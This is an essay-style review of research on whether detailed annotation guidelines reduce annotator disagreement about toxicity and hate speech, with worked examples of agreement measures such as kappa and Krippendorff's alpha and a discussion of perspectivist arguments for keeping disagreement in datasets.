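# Whether detailed annotation guidelines reduce disagreement about toxicity, hate speech and harm

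## How subjective labels are collected and how agreement is measured

Data annotation is the labelling of texts, images or other items, usually so that researchers can study them or engineers can train a program to label new ones. Much of it concerns toxicity, hate speech and harm, because moderation systems need labelled posts and developers of language models need people to judge which answers are harmful. The people who do this work, called annotators, often disagree. One may read a remark about refugees as hate speech while another reads it as a crude opinion about public spending, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

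Dataset builders have responded to disagreement about toxicity, hate speech and harm in two ways. Some write annotation guidelines (definitions, rules and worked examples) and expect annotators who follow them to agree. Others hold that several labels can be right for the same item and that the data should include the disagreement. To choose between these approaches, researchers need to know whether guidelines increase agreement and whether labels that agree because of guidelines are better. The answers depend on what annotators see when they work and how researchers measure agreement.

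### What annotators see and what guidelines contain

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical survey. Each of 56 participants read 20 German tweets on the European refugee crisis in random order. For each tweet, they answered yes or no to whether it was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Anyone who rated a tweet 4 or higher could also name the offending words. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's short rule against hateful conduct above every tweet. The other 31 had no definition and gave their personal opinion.

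Most datasets use far fewer annotators per post. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) reviewed eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse, and nine had roughly five annotators per post or fewer. Dataset builders commonly reduce each post's labels to one by majority vote, which is called aggregation. The aggregated label doesn't show whether three annotators all agreed or split two to one.

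Röttger and colleagues gave one group of annotators the shortest guideline, a single sentence that defines a post as hate speech if it is abusive and targets either a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one. Other projects in their review gave more detail. Davidson and colleagues (2017) added an explanatory paragraph to a brief definition. Talat and Hovy (2016) listed eleven criteria, though some, such as whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag", still left the judgment to the annotator. Caselli and colleagues (2020) wrote a short decision tree. Two projects led by Vidgen in 2021 defined every category, provided very detailed guidelines, and had experts resolve or steer the remaining disagreements. Social media companies have the longest manuals. The rules that a whistleblower leaked from Facebook in March 2021 ran to 300 pages.

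A full guideline therefore has several parts:

- a definition of each label;
- rules for deciding between labels when a post seems to fit more than one, or only partly fits;
- worked examples, with the reason for each label;
- rulings on hard cases, which builders often add once annotators have run into them.

Longer guidelines can settle questions that a one-sentence definition leaves to the annotator. Ross and colleagues discuss the sentence "the refugees will live off our money", which they call generalising and maybe unfair without being sure that it is hate speech. Under the one-sentence definition, an annotator has to decide whether refugees are a protected group and whether a sweeping complaint about money is "abusive". Twitter's 2016 rule listed ethnicity and national origin, among other characteristics, but not refugee status. A manual can answer both questions by listing the protected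 groups and giving an example of a complaint that does or does not count as abusive. The writer of the manual then makes these decisions instead of the annotator.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation by whether annotators should decide for themselves what counts as hateful. In descriptive annotation, annotators answer the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They report their own view and disregard what other people might think, so the labels work like survey answers. In prescriptive annotation, they answer the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They set their own feelings aside and apply the single view set out in the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should openly choose one kind, but many datasets fall somewhere between the two.

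### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure agreement to learn whether other people, given the same posts and instructions, would produce the same labels, a property called reliability. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three forms of it. Stability means that one annotator gives the same label on a second occasion (also called intra-annotator agreement). Replicability means that different annotators, working separately from the same instructions, give the same label. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. Hate speech seldom has a standard that everyone trusts, so researchers usually test replicability.

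A test of written guidelines requires annotators to work alone, using only those guidelines. If they discuss difficult posts, know each other well, or have had undocumented training, agreement rises, but according to Krippendorff it no longer indicates how well a new group would agree using the same document. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, points out that the common practice of adding rules during labelling also breaks these conditions. Detailed guidelines tend to accumulate rulings on hard cases this way, so a sound test of them needs a fixed document and new annotators.

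Reliable labels can also lack validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio remark that two witnesses who share a prejudice can give matching accounts that are both wrong.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that annotators can match without reading the posts. Two people who flip coins to choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" will match half the time, and two who label nearly everything "not hateful" will match far more often.

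Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is how much it did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. In Cohen's version, which is for two annotators, chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label.

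Suppose two annotators label 100 posts and agree on 90. If each calls 10 posts hateful, they would both say "hateful" by chance on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of posts and both say "not hateful" on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Chance agreement is then 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each calls 50 posts hateful, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The table adds a third case, in which each calls only 5 posts hateful.

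| Posts each annotator calls hateful | Both say hateful | Only one says hateful | Both say not hateful | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

All three pairs agree on 90 posts out of 100, but the annotators in the last row never labelled the same post hateful, and their 90% is slightly worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio show why kappa behaves like this. When one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of posts given that label by one annotator that the other annotator also gave it. That share is 5 out of 10 in the middle row, compared with 45 out of 50 in the top row, where neither label is rare.

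The same effect occurs in real projects. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes two annotators who tagged examples from a dataset about whether one statement follows from another. Both used one tag very rarely, and they agreed on its presence or absence 98.99% of the time, but their kappa was nearly zero. Labels in safety data are often similarly lopsided, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models acting as annotators, reports plain percentage agreement alongside the corrected figures.

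Some researchers consider it a defect that kappa can be low when hateful posts are rare, even if annotators agree on most posts. Artstein and Poesio defend this property, and they seem right for hate speech, because annotators who can't agree on which posts are hateful haven't shown that they can tell hateful from harmless, however often they agree on the harmless ones. Kappa values can't be compared directly between datasets with different shares of hateful posts. Annotators who agree on the same percentage of posts may have a kappa of 0.80 on a dataset that is half hateful and 0.44 on one that is a tenth hateful.

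Giving every group of annotators the same posts removes most of this problem, but a strict definition can still reduce the number of posts that annotators call hateful, say from 50 to 10 in the example. Kappa would then drop from 0.80 to 0.44 even though the annotators agreed just as often. Interpreting an experiment on guidelines therefore requires the share of hateful labels in each group as well as the kappa.

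Fleiss' kappa is the usual measure for projects with more than two annotators. For each post, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three annotators split two to one, one pair out of three agrees. It then averages these shares over all posts and corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from everyone's labels pooled together. If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 posts and each calls 10 hateful, both Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are 0.44. If one instead calls 5 hateful and the other 15, and they still agree on 90, Fleiss' kappa stays the same but Cohen's rises to 0.46, because annotators with different rates would agree less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard this rise as a serious fault, since a systematic difference between annotators is itself evidence of unreliability.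 In practice the gap between the two approaches is seldom large, and Artstein and Poesio show that it shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha instead. (Krippendorff devised it, so the advice is not disinterested.) Alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators and allows missing labels, which is useful when each annotator sees only part of a dataset. It also works for rating scales, because researchers can count a large difference as worse than a small one. On a six-point scale of offensiveness, for example, ratings of 1 and 6 can count as a greater disagreement than ratings of 5 and 6, while ordinary kappa counts both disagreements equally.

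Taking the order of ratings into account can change alpha considerably. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how strong a political challenger appeared, from sure loser to likely winner, and not everyone rated every article. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation respected the order of the four ratings and 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated categories. Most disagreements were only one step apart. Rare labels also affect alpha. In the worked example above, alpha is 0.45 for the pair who each called 10 posts hateful and 0.80 for the pair who each called 50 hateful, almost the same as kappa.

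Krippendorff recommends an agreement score of at least 0.80, or about 0.67 where tentative conclusions are acceptable. These thresholds are conventions rather than the result of a calculation. Artstein and Poesio report that he proposed the lower figure very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". A scale from Landis and Koch (1977), popular in medicine, is far more lenient. It would class the kappa of 0.44 as "moderate" agreement, where Krippendorff would reject the data. In *Counting on Consensus*, a recent guide to these measures, James (2026) notes that researchers have never settled on one set of thresholds and asks them to publish a margin of error with each figure. In the newspaper example, the 95% interval around the alpha of 0.76 runs from 0.71 to 0.81, so agreement could be above or below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80.

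### Why annotators disagree

A single coefficient lumps together disagreements that arise in quite different ways. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, set out the main sources, several of them with examples from hate speech. Telling them apart in real data takes separate methods, but the possible causes themselves make a short list:

- **A slip:** the annotator's attention drifts, or the annotator misreads the instructions.
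- **An unclear rule:** the guidelines do not cover the case, and annotators fill the gap in different ways.
- **An ambiguous text:** in "I will take this bitch out", the speaker may mean a woman or a dog.
- **Missing context:** a slur may be hateful from one writer and a reclaimed word from another, and the post does not show who wrote it.
- **A difference of values:** everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people differ on whether boomers can be targets of hate speech at all.

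Guidelines can address some of these causes more easily than others, though the last example shows that the division isn't always clear. Twitter's 2016 rule listed age as a protected characteristic. Annotators who apply it no longer have to decide whether a generation deserves protection, so they could give the same label even if their opinions differ. They would still have to decide whether "I hate" amounts to an attack, and the rule did not help with that.

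## The case for detailed guidelines

The argument for detailed guidelines is that a system which must apply one policy needs labels that encode that policy. A social media company that bans hate speech, for example, has to apply the same policy to every user, and it trains its moderation program on posts that people have labelled. If annotators label a post such as "I hate boomers" by their own values, some will call it hateful and others harmless. A program trained on both kinds of label learns neither view consistently, and the company's policy may differ from both. Röttger and colleagues make this argument while accepting that there can be several valid views of such a post.

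Large platforms already expect this of their human moderators. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language model that reads a written policy and applies it to posts. Its two lead authors work for the company that makes the model. The paper reports that frontline reviewers mostly have no discretion. Hundreds or thousands of people have to reach the same decision about the same post, so policy teams write rules that leave as little as possible to individual judgment and often tell reviewers when to pass a case on for closer review.

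### Disagreement as a fault to trace

If annotators are reporting their own opinions, two people who disagree may both have done the job correctly. Low agreement then shows that the subject is contentious, but it is little evidence about the quality of the data. If annotators are instead applying one written view, disagreement is what Röttger and colleagues call "a call to action", because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Dataset builders can deal with misapplied guidelines by having experts correct the labels, by using statistical methods to find likely errors, or by letting a majority vote outweigh them. Inadequate guidelines need rewriting, and already labelled posts may need new labels.

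For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of Arabic, French and Swahili texts labelled for gender-based abuse, the researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements. They found that their definition of gendered content did not properly cover men insulted with slurs for women. They decided that such texts are gendered but usually not gender-based violence, because they don't directly target a minoritised gender. Annotators then relabelled the earlier texts under the new rule. A majority vote would have given each of those texts a label without revealing the gap in the definition.

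Chakrabarti and colleagues look for gaps of this kind before people do most of the labelling. They write a policy, have a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and have an automated labelling system apply both versions to the same posts. If a post gets different labels under the two versions, the policy's wording is probably ambiguous at that point. The team reviews only those posts, revises the policy and repeats the process until the two sets of labels match with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is a perfect match.) This method finds weak wording with little human effort, but the score only measures how consistently one system applies two wordings of the same policy, so people could still disagree about a policy that passes.

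Written rules also let outsiders see which view of hate speech the labels are based on. Anyone who thinks a policy should protect refugees can check whether its list of protected groups includes them and object if it doesn't. Critics can't do this when annotators have relied on their own sense of what is hateful, because there is no written policy to check.

Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets that leave subjectivity unmanaged. If three annotators label each post using a loose definition, the labels are too inconsistent to train a model to apply one policy. They are also a poor survey of opinion, because three people can't represent a population and nobody told them clearly to give their own views. Röttger and colleagues argue that most language datasets have ended up in this "undesirable middle ground."

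### Vague criteria and personal judgment

To show the range, Röttger and colleagues arranged their eleven abuse datasets from the most descriptive to the most prescriptive:

- **Very descriptive:** two toxicity datasets by Sap and colleagues (2019 and 2021) and one by Kumar and colleagues (2021), whose questions clearly invite personal opinions, though none of the three states this as an aim.
- **Moderately descriptive:** Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), who collected the views of expert annotators and left their disagreements unresolved.
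- **Neither:** Talat and Hovy (2016) and Davidson and colleagues (2017).
- **Moderately prescriptive:** Zampieri and colleagues (2019), Founta and colleagues (2018) and Caselli and colleagues (2020), who supplied some formal criteria, finer definitions or a decision tree, but no comprehensive manual.
- **Very prescriptive:** the two datasets that Vidgen led in 2021.

The researchers, including Vidgen, made the ranking themselves from what each project published, but the middle of the list is still informative. Talat and Hovy's criteria look detailed but include the "problematic" hashtag, and "problematic" only restates the question the annotator is trying to answer. Zampieri and colleagues' guidelines were much shorter, but they included the use of profanity, which two annotators can check in roughly the same way.

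One hashtag in Talat and Hovy's data was #BanIslam. An annotator who reads it as an attack on Muslims will call it problematic, while one who reads it as hostility to a religion may not. Dutch law makes this distinction, protecting the members of a religion but leaving ample room for negative statements about the religion itself. A one-sentence guideline could settle whether calls to ban a religion count as attacks on its followers. Davidson and colleagues' definition also left room for disagreement because it depended partly on the writer's intent, which annotators had to guess.

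Chakrabarti and colleagues make the same contrast with two invented policies. The first, "Prohibit offensive content about protected groups", leaves readers to judge for themselves what is offensive. The second prohibits calls for violence, defines violence and lists the protected groups, so readers have much less to decide. It is also far narrower, which is a drawback of precision. Many posts that most people would call hateful contain no call for violence, so a company that wants to remove them has to write further rules for insults, stereotypes and other hateful content.

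### Three difficulties

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties with prescriptive annotation, the first of which is writing the guidelines. The writers need to know both the subject and the posts being labelled, and they can't foresee every case. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. The writers must also choose which view to encode, and they may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

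Annotators can't keep a long manual in mind without training, and they need enough time to look things up and an interface that makes it easy. Röttger and colleagues see this as one reason projects increasingly use people with relevant experience instead of untrained crowd workers. Detailed guidelines therefore raise the cost of every label, as well as the cost of preparing the project.

The last difficulty is that subjectivity persists. Some posts fall into gaps in the guidelines, and annotators can be biased even where the guidance is explicit. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues (2019), who found racial bias in hate speech labels and reduced it with targeted prompts but could not eliminate it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31 of them. They settled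 21 by discussion, refining the guidelines as they did so, and left 10 to a third annotator. Using the refined guidelines, they then disagreed on 120 posts in a set of "near-moderated" posts and 163 in a set of moderated ones. This left the third annotator many posts to decide, mostly about rudeness, intolerance and threats. Those sets presumably held harder posts, so the counts don't show whether the refinement helped.

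Supporters of guidelines disagree about whom to hire as annotators. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that a precise codebook reduces subjectivity enough that annotators don't need to share the experiences of the people under attack. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even when the guidelines discourage personal views. Their advice seems safer, because annotators may fail to recognise a coded insult even when the codebook counts such insults as hate speech.

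### Building a definition from five choices

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, tackle the first difficulty, writing the guidelines. They drew on law and social science and don't propose a single definition of hate speech. They break the definition into five choices, which each project makes according to its purpose:

1. **Which groups count as targets?** Belgian law includes groups defined by language, while Dutch law does not.
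2. **Does a group's social position matter?** A project can treat dominant groups like any others, exclude them, or include them under stricter conditions, such as only when someone calls for violence against them.
3. **Does it matter who is speaking?** A project might exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group, or give artists more freedom. Often annotators see only the text and can't apply such a rule.
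4. **What links the abuse to the group?** The text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it becomes hate speech only if the writer adds, for example, a slur against the person's group.
5. **What could the words lead to?** Incitement to violence or hatred normally counts. A project can add discrimination and group insults.

The choices then become questions for annotators. Khurana and colleagues work through a guideline for a platform that removes posts which break Dutch hate speech law. The annotator first asks whether the target of an abusive text belongs to a listed group. A note explains that dominant and non-dominant groups both count. The annotator next looks for a stereotype, group characteristic or slur, and then asks whether the text incites violence, hatred or discrimination, or insults the group. If the answer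 to any of these questions is "no", the annotator stops and labels the text "not hate speech". The annotator labels incitement "hate speech", but asks one more question about an insult, because the Dutch law on group insult does not cover gender.

Khurana and colleagues give an example of a mild group insult, a complaint that women have a horrible sense of fashion. Gender is on the list of targets, and the sentence names the group. It doesn't incite anything, so the annotator reaches the last question and labels it "not hate speech". The same complaint about a religious group would be labelled "hate speech". Annotators might find both results absurd, but they could all reach them. The guideline also asks them to note whether the speaker is an artist or politician at work, and leaves the consequences to a judge.

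Researchers can use the same method to keep differences of opinion that they want to study. For example, if they want to know which groups annotators regard as possible victims, they can leave the list of targets open and fix the other criteria. Disagreement will then be easier to interpret, because annotators answer each question separately and researchers can see whether a "no" was about the group or the severity of the words.

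Khurana and colleagues checked the published definitions and stated focus of 20 English datasets against the five choices. Eighteen specified the target groups, but only five made clear whether dominant groups counted, and only six stated what kind of reference to a group the text had to contain. None mentioned the speaker. Where a dataset left a choice unstated, either the annotators had to decide for themselves or the builders had a rule that users of the data can't see.

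Khurana and colleagues argue, but don't test, that a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline cases. They also name problems that a definition can't solve alone. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, so annotators still need examples that show how severe a threat must be. Annotators' backgrounds will still affect what they notice, and people will differ over when a harmful remark deserves protection as part of public debate.

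### Recording the guideline instead of the label

Guidelines help only if annotators use them, and an ordinary label doesn't show whether they did. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that shows which guidelines annotators use. Researchers first remove every mention of the final labels from the guidelines. Annotators record which guidelines apply to each text, without knowing what label will follow. The researchers then convert these guidelines into labels using a fixed table.

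Suppose three annotators read an invented post: "Shut the asylum hostel on Mill Road. Those people are a plague and the council makes us pay for them." The guidelines list asylum seekers as a protected group. Guideline 1 covers comparing a protected group to vermin or disease, guideline 2 covers demands to exclude a protected group from a place, and guideline 3 covers criticism of public spending. In the conversion table, the first two count as hateful and the third does not.

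| Annotator | Guideline recorded | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1: comparison to disease | Hateful |
| B | 2: demand for exclusion | Hateful |
| C | 3: criticism of public spending | Not hateful |

If only the labels were recorded, A and B would outvote C two to one, and C would look careless. The recorded guidelines show that A and B had different reasons and that C applied a real guideline to a real part of the post. The manual is at fault because it has no rule for a complaint about spending that also compares people to a disease. The builders can add that rule. If the platform later decides to permit demands for exclusion, they can change one entry in the table, which will change only B's label without anyone having to reread the post.

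Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a related task, deciding whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Two annotators assigned labels in the usual way, and two recorded guidelines from a set of 12. Each pair worked through the same two batches of 100 sentences. Krippendorff's alpha for the final labels was 0.54 and 0.62 for the usual method, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the new one. Recording guidelines did not increase agreement, although two pairs of annotators are too few to show that doing so reduced agreement.

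Recording guidelines let the researchers see disagreements about the rules that labels alone would have hidden. Alpha for the choice of guideline was only 0.29 and 0.39. The pair who recorded guidelines chose different ones for 115 sentences but gave the same label to 66 of them, more than half. The other pair said they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the rules by then, but it is impossible to tell from their labels. Recording guidelines increased the time for a batch from 60 minutes to about 150.

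A simpler design would ask annotators for both the guideline and the label, as Jikeli and colleagues (2023) did for antisemitic tweets. Ruggeri and colleagues object that annotators could choose the label first and then find a guideline to justify it. The newer *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of models that moderate posts with images, also breaks platform policies into single rules and records which of them each case activates. It leaves out rules that depend on private information or an account's history, because annotators couldn't judge those from the post.

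Hiding the labels may have a drawback, however. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of judging whether something breaks a rule. The researchers collected 2,000 items in each of four settings (online comments, clothing, meals and pets) and wrote a rule for each setting that prohibited three features. Some participants saw only the features and marked which were present, and the researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. The two methods should be logically equivalent, but marking features produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and clothing, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging a violation, since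 a mistake could harm someone.

Annotators who record which guidelines apply without seeing the labels might be harsher for the same reason. The evidence is indirect, because Ruggeri's annotators worked from full guidelines, while Balagopalan's participants answered short questions about features. Builders could check by asking a second group to judge some of the same posts directly. Balagopalan and colleagues extend their criticism to prescriptive annotation in general, because they think it also asks annotators for facts. That seems less convincing, because Röttger and colleagues ask whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech, which is close to asking whether it breaks a rule.

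### Who chooses the view

The most serious objection to detailed guidelines is that someone has to choose the one view they encode. Better drafting doesn't remove this problem, because a clear guideline can encode a bad policy as consistently as a good one. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote policies on the same subject that ranged from permissive to very strict, so that a post could be a violation under one and acceptable under another. Their method required each policy to be clear, whether or not it was wise.

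Supporters can reply that someone makes the choice even without detailed guidelines. If a project gives three annotators a vague definition and takes a majority vote, the label reflects the view of whichever two happened to agree. Nobody selected those two to set policy, and the rule they followed isn't written down for others to read. Written guidelines at least let others find the choice and dispute it. Khurana and colleagues dispute their own Dutch example, calling its exclusion of gender from group insults debatable and its list of protected groups a limited view of LGBTQ+ people. Writing the rules down also lets more people help shape them, as when the *ALTO* researchers revised their definitions with the annotators.

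This reply works only if builders publish the guidelines. The public could read Facebook's 300 pages because someone leaked them, and Chakrabarti and colleagues complain that most public test sets come without the instructions their annotators received. Ruggeri and colleagues' method requires builders to release the guidelines with the data, since readers can't interpret a record that guideline 2 applied without the text of guideline 2. Even then, the reply supports writing the choice down but doesn't establish that a dataset should encode only one view. Critics also charge that guidelines force annotators to agree.

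## The case for keeping disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early version of this charge. They list seven "myths" about human annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. The third is "Detailed Guidelines Help". They concede that increasingly precise guidelines eliminate disagreement, but deny that the labels get better. In their view, annotators end up choosing labels they may not think are valid, and researchers lose information about which examples were vague or ambiguous. Other researchers later developed this argument into perspectivism, the position that differing labels on subjective items can all be valid and that datasets should keep them.

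### Agreement on a doubtful label

Aroyo and Welty give an example from relation extraction, the task of recording how two things mentioned in a sentence relate to each other. The 2002 guidelines for ACE, a research programme on extracting information from text, included the rule that "geographic relations are assumed to be static". Aroyo and Welty apply it to the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." Annotators who follow the rule must record that Lewinsky is located in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. They would agree perfectly, but a program trained on such labels would learn to record people as being in places they have just left.

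The example shows that annotators can agree on a poor label. It doesn't show that detailed guidelines usually have this effect, because the ACE team could have written an equally precise rule that produced better labels, such as one to record where the person is at the time of the sentence. Aroyo and Welty say that in their experience detailed guidelines don't raise quality, but they don't compare labels collected under short and long guidelines.

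Aroyo and Welty have better evidence that disagreement contains information. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence saying that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence about the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce and people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The split votes show that the wartime sentence doesn't clearly express either relation. Aroyo and Welty therefore give clear sentences more weight when they train and test a program. A guideline to choose "treats" whenever a sentence mentions a disease and its cure would have hidden the difference between the two sentences.

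This evidence comes from relation extraction, mostly in medical texts, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to toxicity or hate speech. If Lewinsky had left the capital, the ACE label was wrong. But when a platform's policy counts "I hate boomers" as hateful, no comparable fact could make that label wrong, and an annotator who applies the policy while disagreeing with it is doing what prescriptive annotation requires. For hate speech, perspectivists need a further argument that annotators' own views matter.

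### Several valid labels

Perspectivists defend three claims, which need different kinds of support:

- Several labels can be valid for the same item.
- Majority vote erases minority views.
- Models and tests improve when the data include disagreement.

One can accept one of these and reject another. Röttger and colleagues, for example, accept the first but still recommend a single written policy for moderation. A program might also learn more from split votes than from majority labels even if many of the splits came from uncertainty rather than conflicting values.

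*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) is mainly about the claim about validity. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Human label variation means plausible differences between labels, whether they come from an ambiguous text, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion or a question with several correct answers. It excludes errors such as lapses of attention. This definition is hard to apply to data because a dataset records a slip and a considered minority opinion in the same way. Plank acknowledges that researchers have largely overlooked how to tell them apart.

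Khurana and colleagues (2026) divide the plausible differences further. They call a text ambiguous if readers lack information needed to interpret it, and "polyphonic" if several views of it are valid. "Wow, they are such a great community" can be both, because the writer may or may not be sarcastic, and readers who detect sarcasm may still differ on how serious the insult is. More context could settle whether the writer was sarcastic, but not how much an insult has to hurt before it counts as hate speech.

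They also argue that some texts need only one label even in a subjective task, such as an openly hateful call to exclude a group from society. The claim that several labels can be valid therefore applies to fewer posts than "hate speech is subjective" suggests. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies perspectivism to political science, also distinguishes disagreement that better study design can reduce from disagreement that reflects annotators' identities and cannot be reduced. On this view, a perspectivist can welcome a guideline that explains an unclear category and still object to one that decides a question of values.

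### Weak and strong perspectivism

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes two forms of perspectivism. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect several people's labels or opinions for each item, then reduce them to one label. Under strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels when they train or test a model.

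For the weak form, Cabitza and colleagues accept a vote or a meeting that ends in one agreed position, as long as everyone has had a say. A dataset with three annotators per post and a majority vote could qualify, and so could a project that used discussions among annotators to improve its guidelines. Only the strong form conflicts with giving each post a single label. Definitions vary, however. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) requires even weak perspectivists to preserve the separate labels, and reserves "strong" for using them in training, evaluation and explanation.

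Cabitza and colleagues support the strong form with two of their earlier studies, in which the majority label represented few of the people who produced it. In a study of emotion recognition, annotators agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In a radiology study, 13 specialists examined 427 images, and none of them matched the majority on more than 89% of cases. The radiology result doesn't establish that the outvoted judgments were valid, because a patient either has an injury or does not, and a specialist who departs from the majority may be mistaken.

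### Whose views a majority vote removes

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that dissent among annotators is often systematic. When it is, a majority vote removes more than random noise and does not treat all annotators alike. They cite Talat (2016), who found that feminist and anti-racist activists consistently labelled hate speech differently from crowd workers, and Patton and colleagues (2019), who found that people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on general crowdwork platforms. If one of them labels a post alongside two people without that experience, the majority vote will usually discard the better-informed label.

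Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues add that majority labels can contradict each other. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators, most of one group may find the phrase offensive while most of the other find it harmless. The posts then get opposite labels even if every annotator was consistent. This is a sound objection to majority votes on personal opinions, but supporters of guidelines can use it too, because a rule about the phrase would also have removed the contradiction.

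*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case against majority voting. The review started with all 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on language processing, machine learning, human-computer interaction and the ethics of AI. A keyword search narrowed these to 3,043, screening titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full papers left 346, which three researchers then grouped by theme.

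Munir and colleagues conclude that majority voting silences minority perspectives, particularly in judgments of toxicity and safety, and usually produces a Western, white and male perspective. They also criticise kappa and alpha because a project can raise its score by removing the annotators or labels that diverge. Finally, they describe "performative alignment", in which workers who could lose their pay for a rejected label try to guess what the client wants and suppress their own judgment.

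Performative alignment adds an economic reason for Aroyo and Welty's complaint, since annotators may agree under a guideline partly because they fear losing pay. It is also a problem for perspectivists, because annotators under the same pressure may not give their honest opinions even when a project asks for them. Removing the guideline would therefore not be enough to reveal what annotators think.

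The review is better evidence of what researchers have argued than of how much harm majority voting does. Its findings are themes that the reviewers identified by interpreting the papers, and it doesn't estimate how often a majority vote overrules a minority group. Two conferences on human-computer interaction supplied 187 of the 346 papers, while the main language-processing and machine-learning conferences supplied only 55, partly because the reviewers filtered machine-learning papers more strictly. Gordon and colleagues (2022), whose study is in the collection, did quantify the problem. They built Jury Learning, a system that predicts how a chosen mix of people would vote on a post. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the mix altered 14% of toxicity decisions.

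### Keeping disagreement in practice

The simplest step is to publish more than the final label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) sets out four levels of detail: one aggregated label per item, the share of annotators who chose each label, every annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, and those labels plus information about the annotators' backgrounds. Plank urges dataset builders to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

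If ten annotators give their own opinion of "I hate boomers", four might call it hateful and six might not. A majority vote would label it "not hateful", while a label distribution would record 0.4 for "hateful" and 0.6 for "not hateful". If two of the six changed their minds, the majority label would flip, while the distribution's value for "hateful" would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

The two records also train a program differently. Given a post, the program outputs a probability *p* that it is hateful. Training adjusts the program to reduce a penalty, commonly cross-entropy:

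penalty = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here *q* is the target. It is 0 under the majority vote and 0.4 under the distribution.

| Program's probability that the post is hateful | Penalty under majority vote | Penalty under label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

Researchers call the single majority answer a hard label and the distribution of annotators' answers a soft label. With the hard label, the penalty falls as the program becomes more certain that the post is harmless, whereas with the soft label it is lowest when the program's probability matches the annotators' 0.4 and nearly twice as high for a confident answer.

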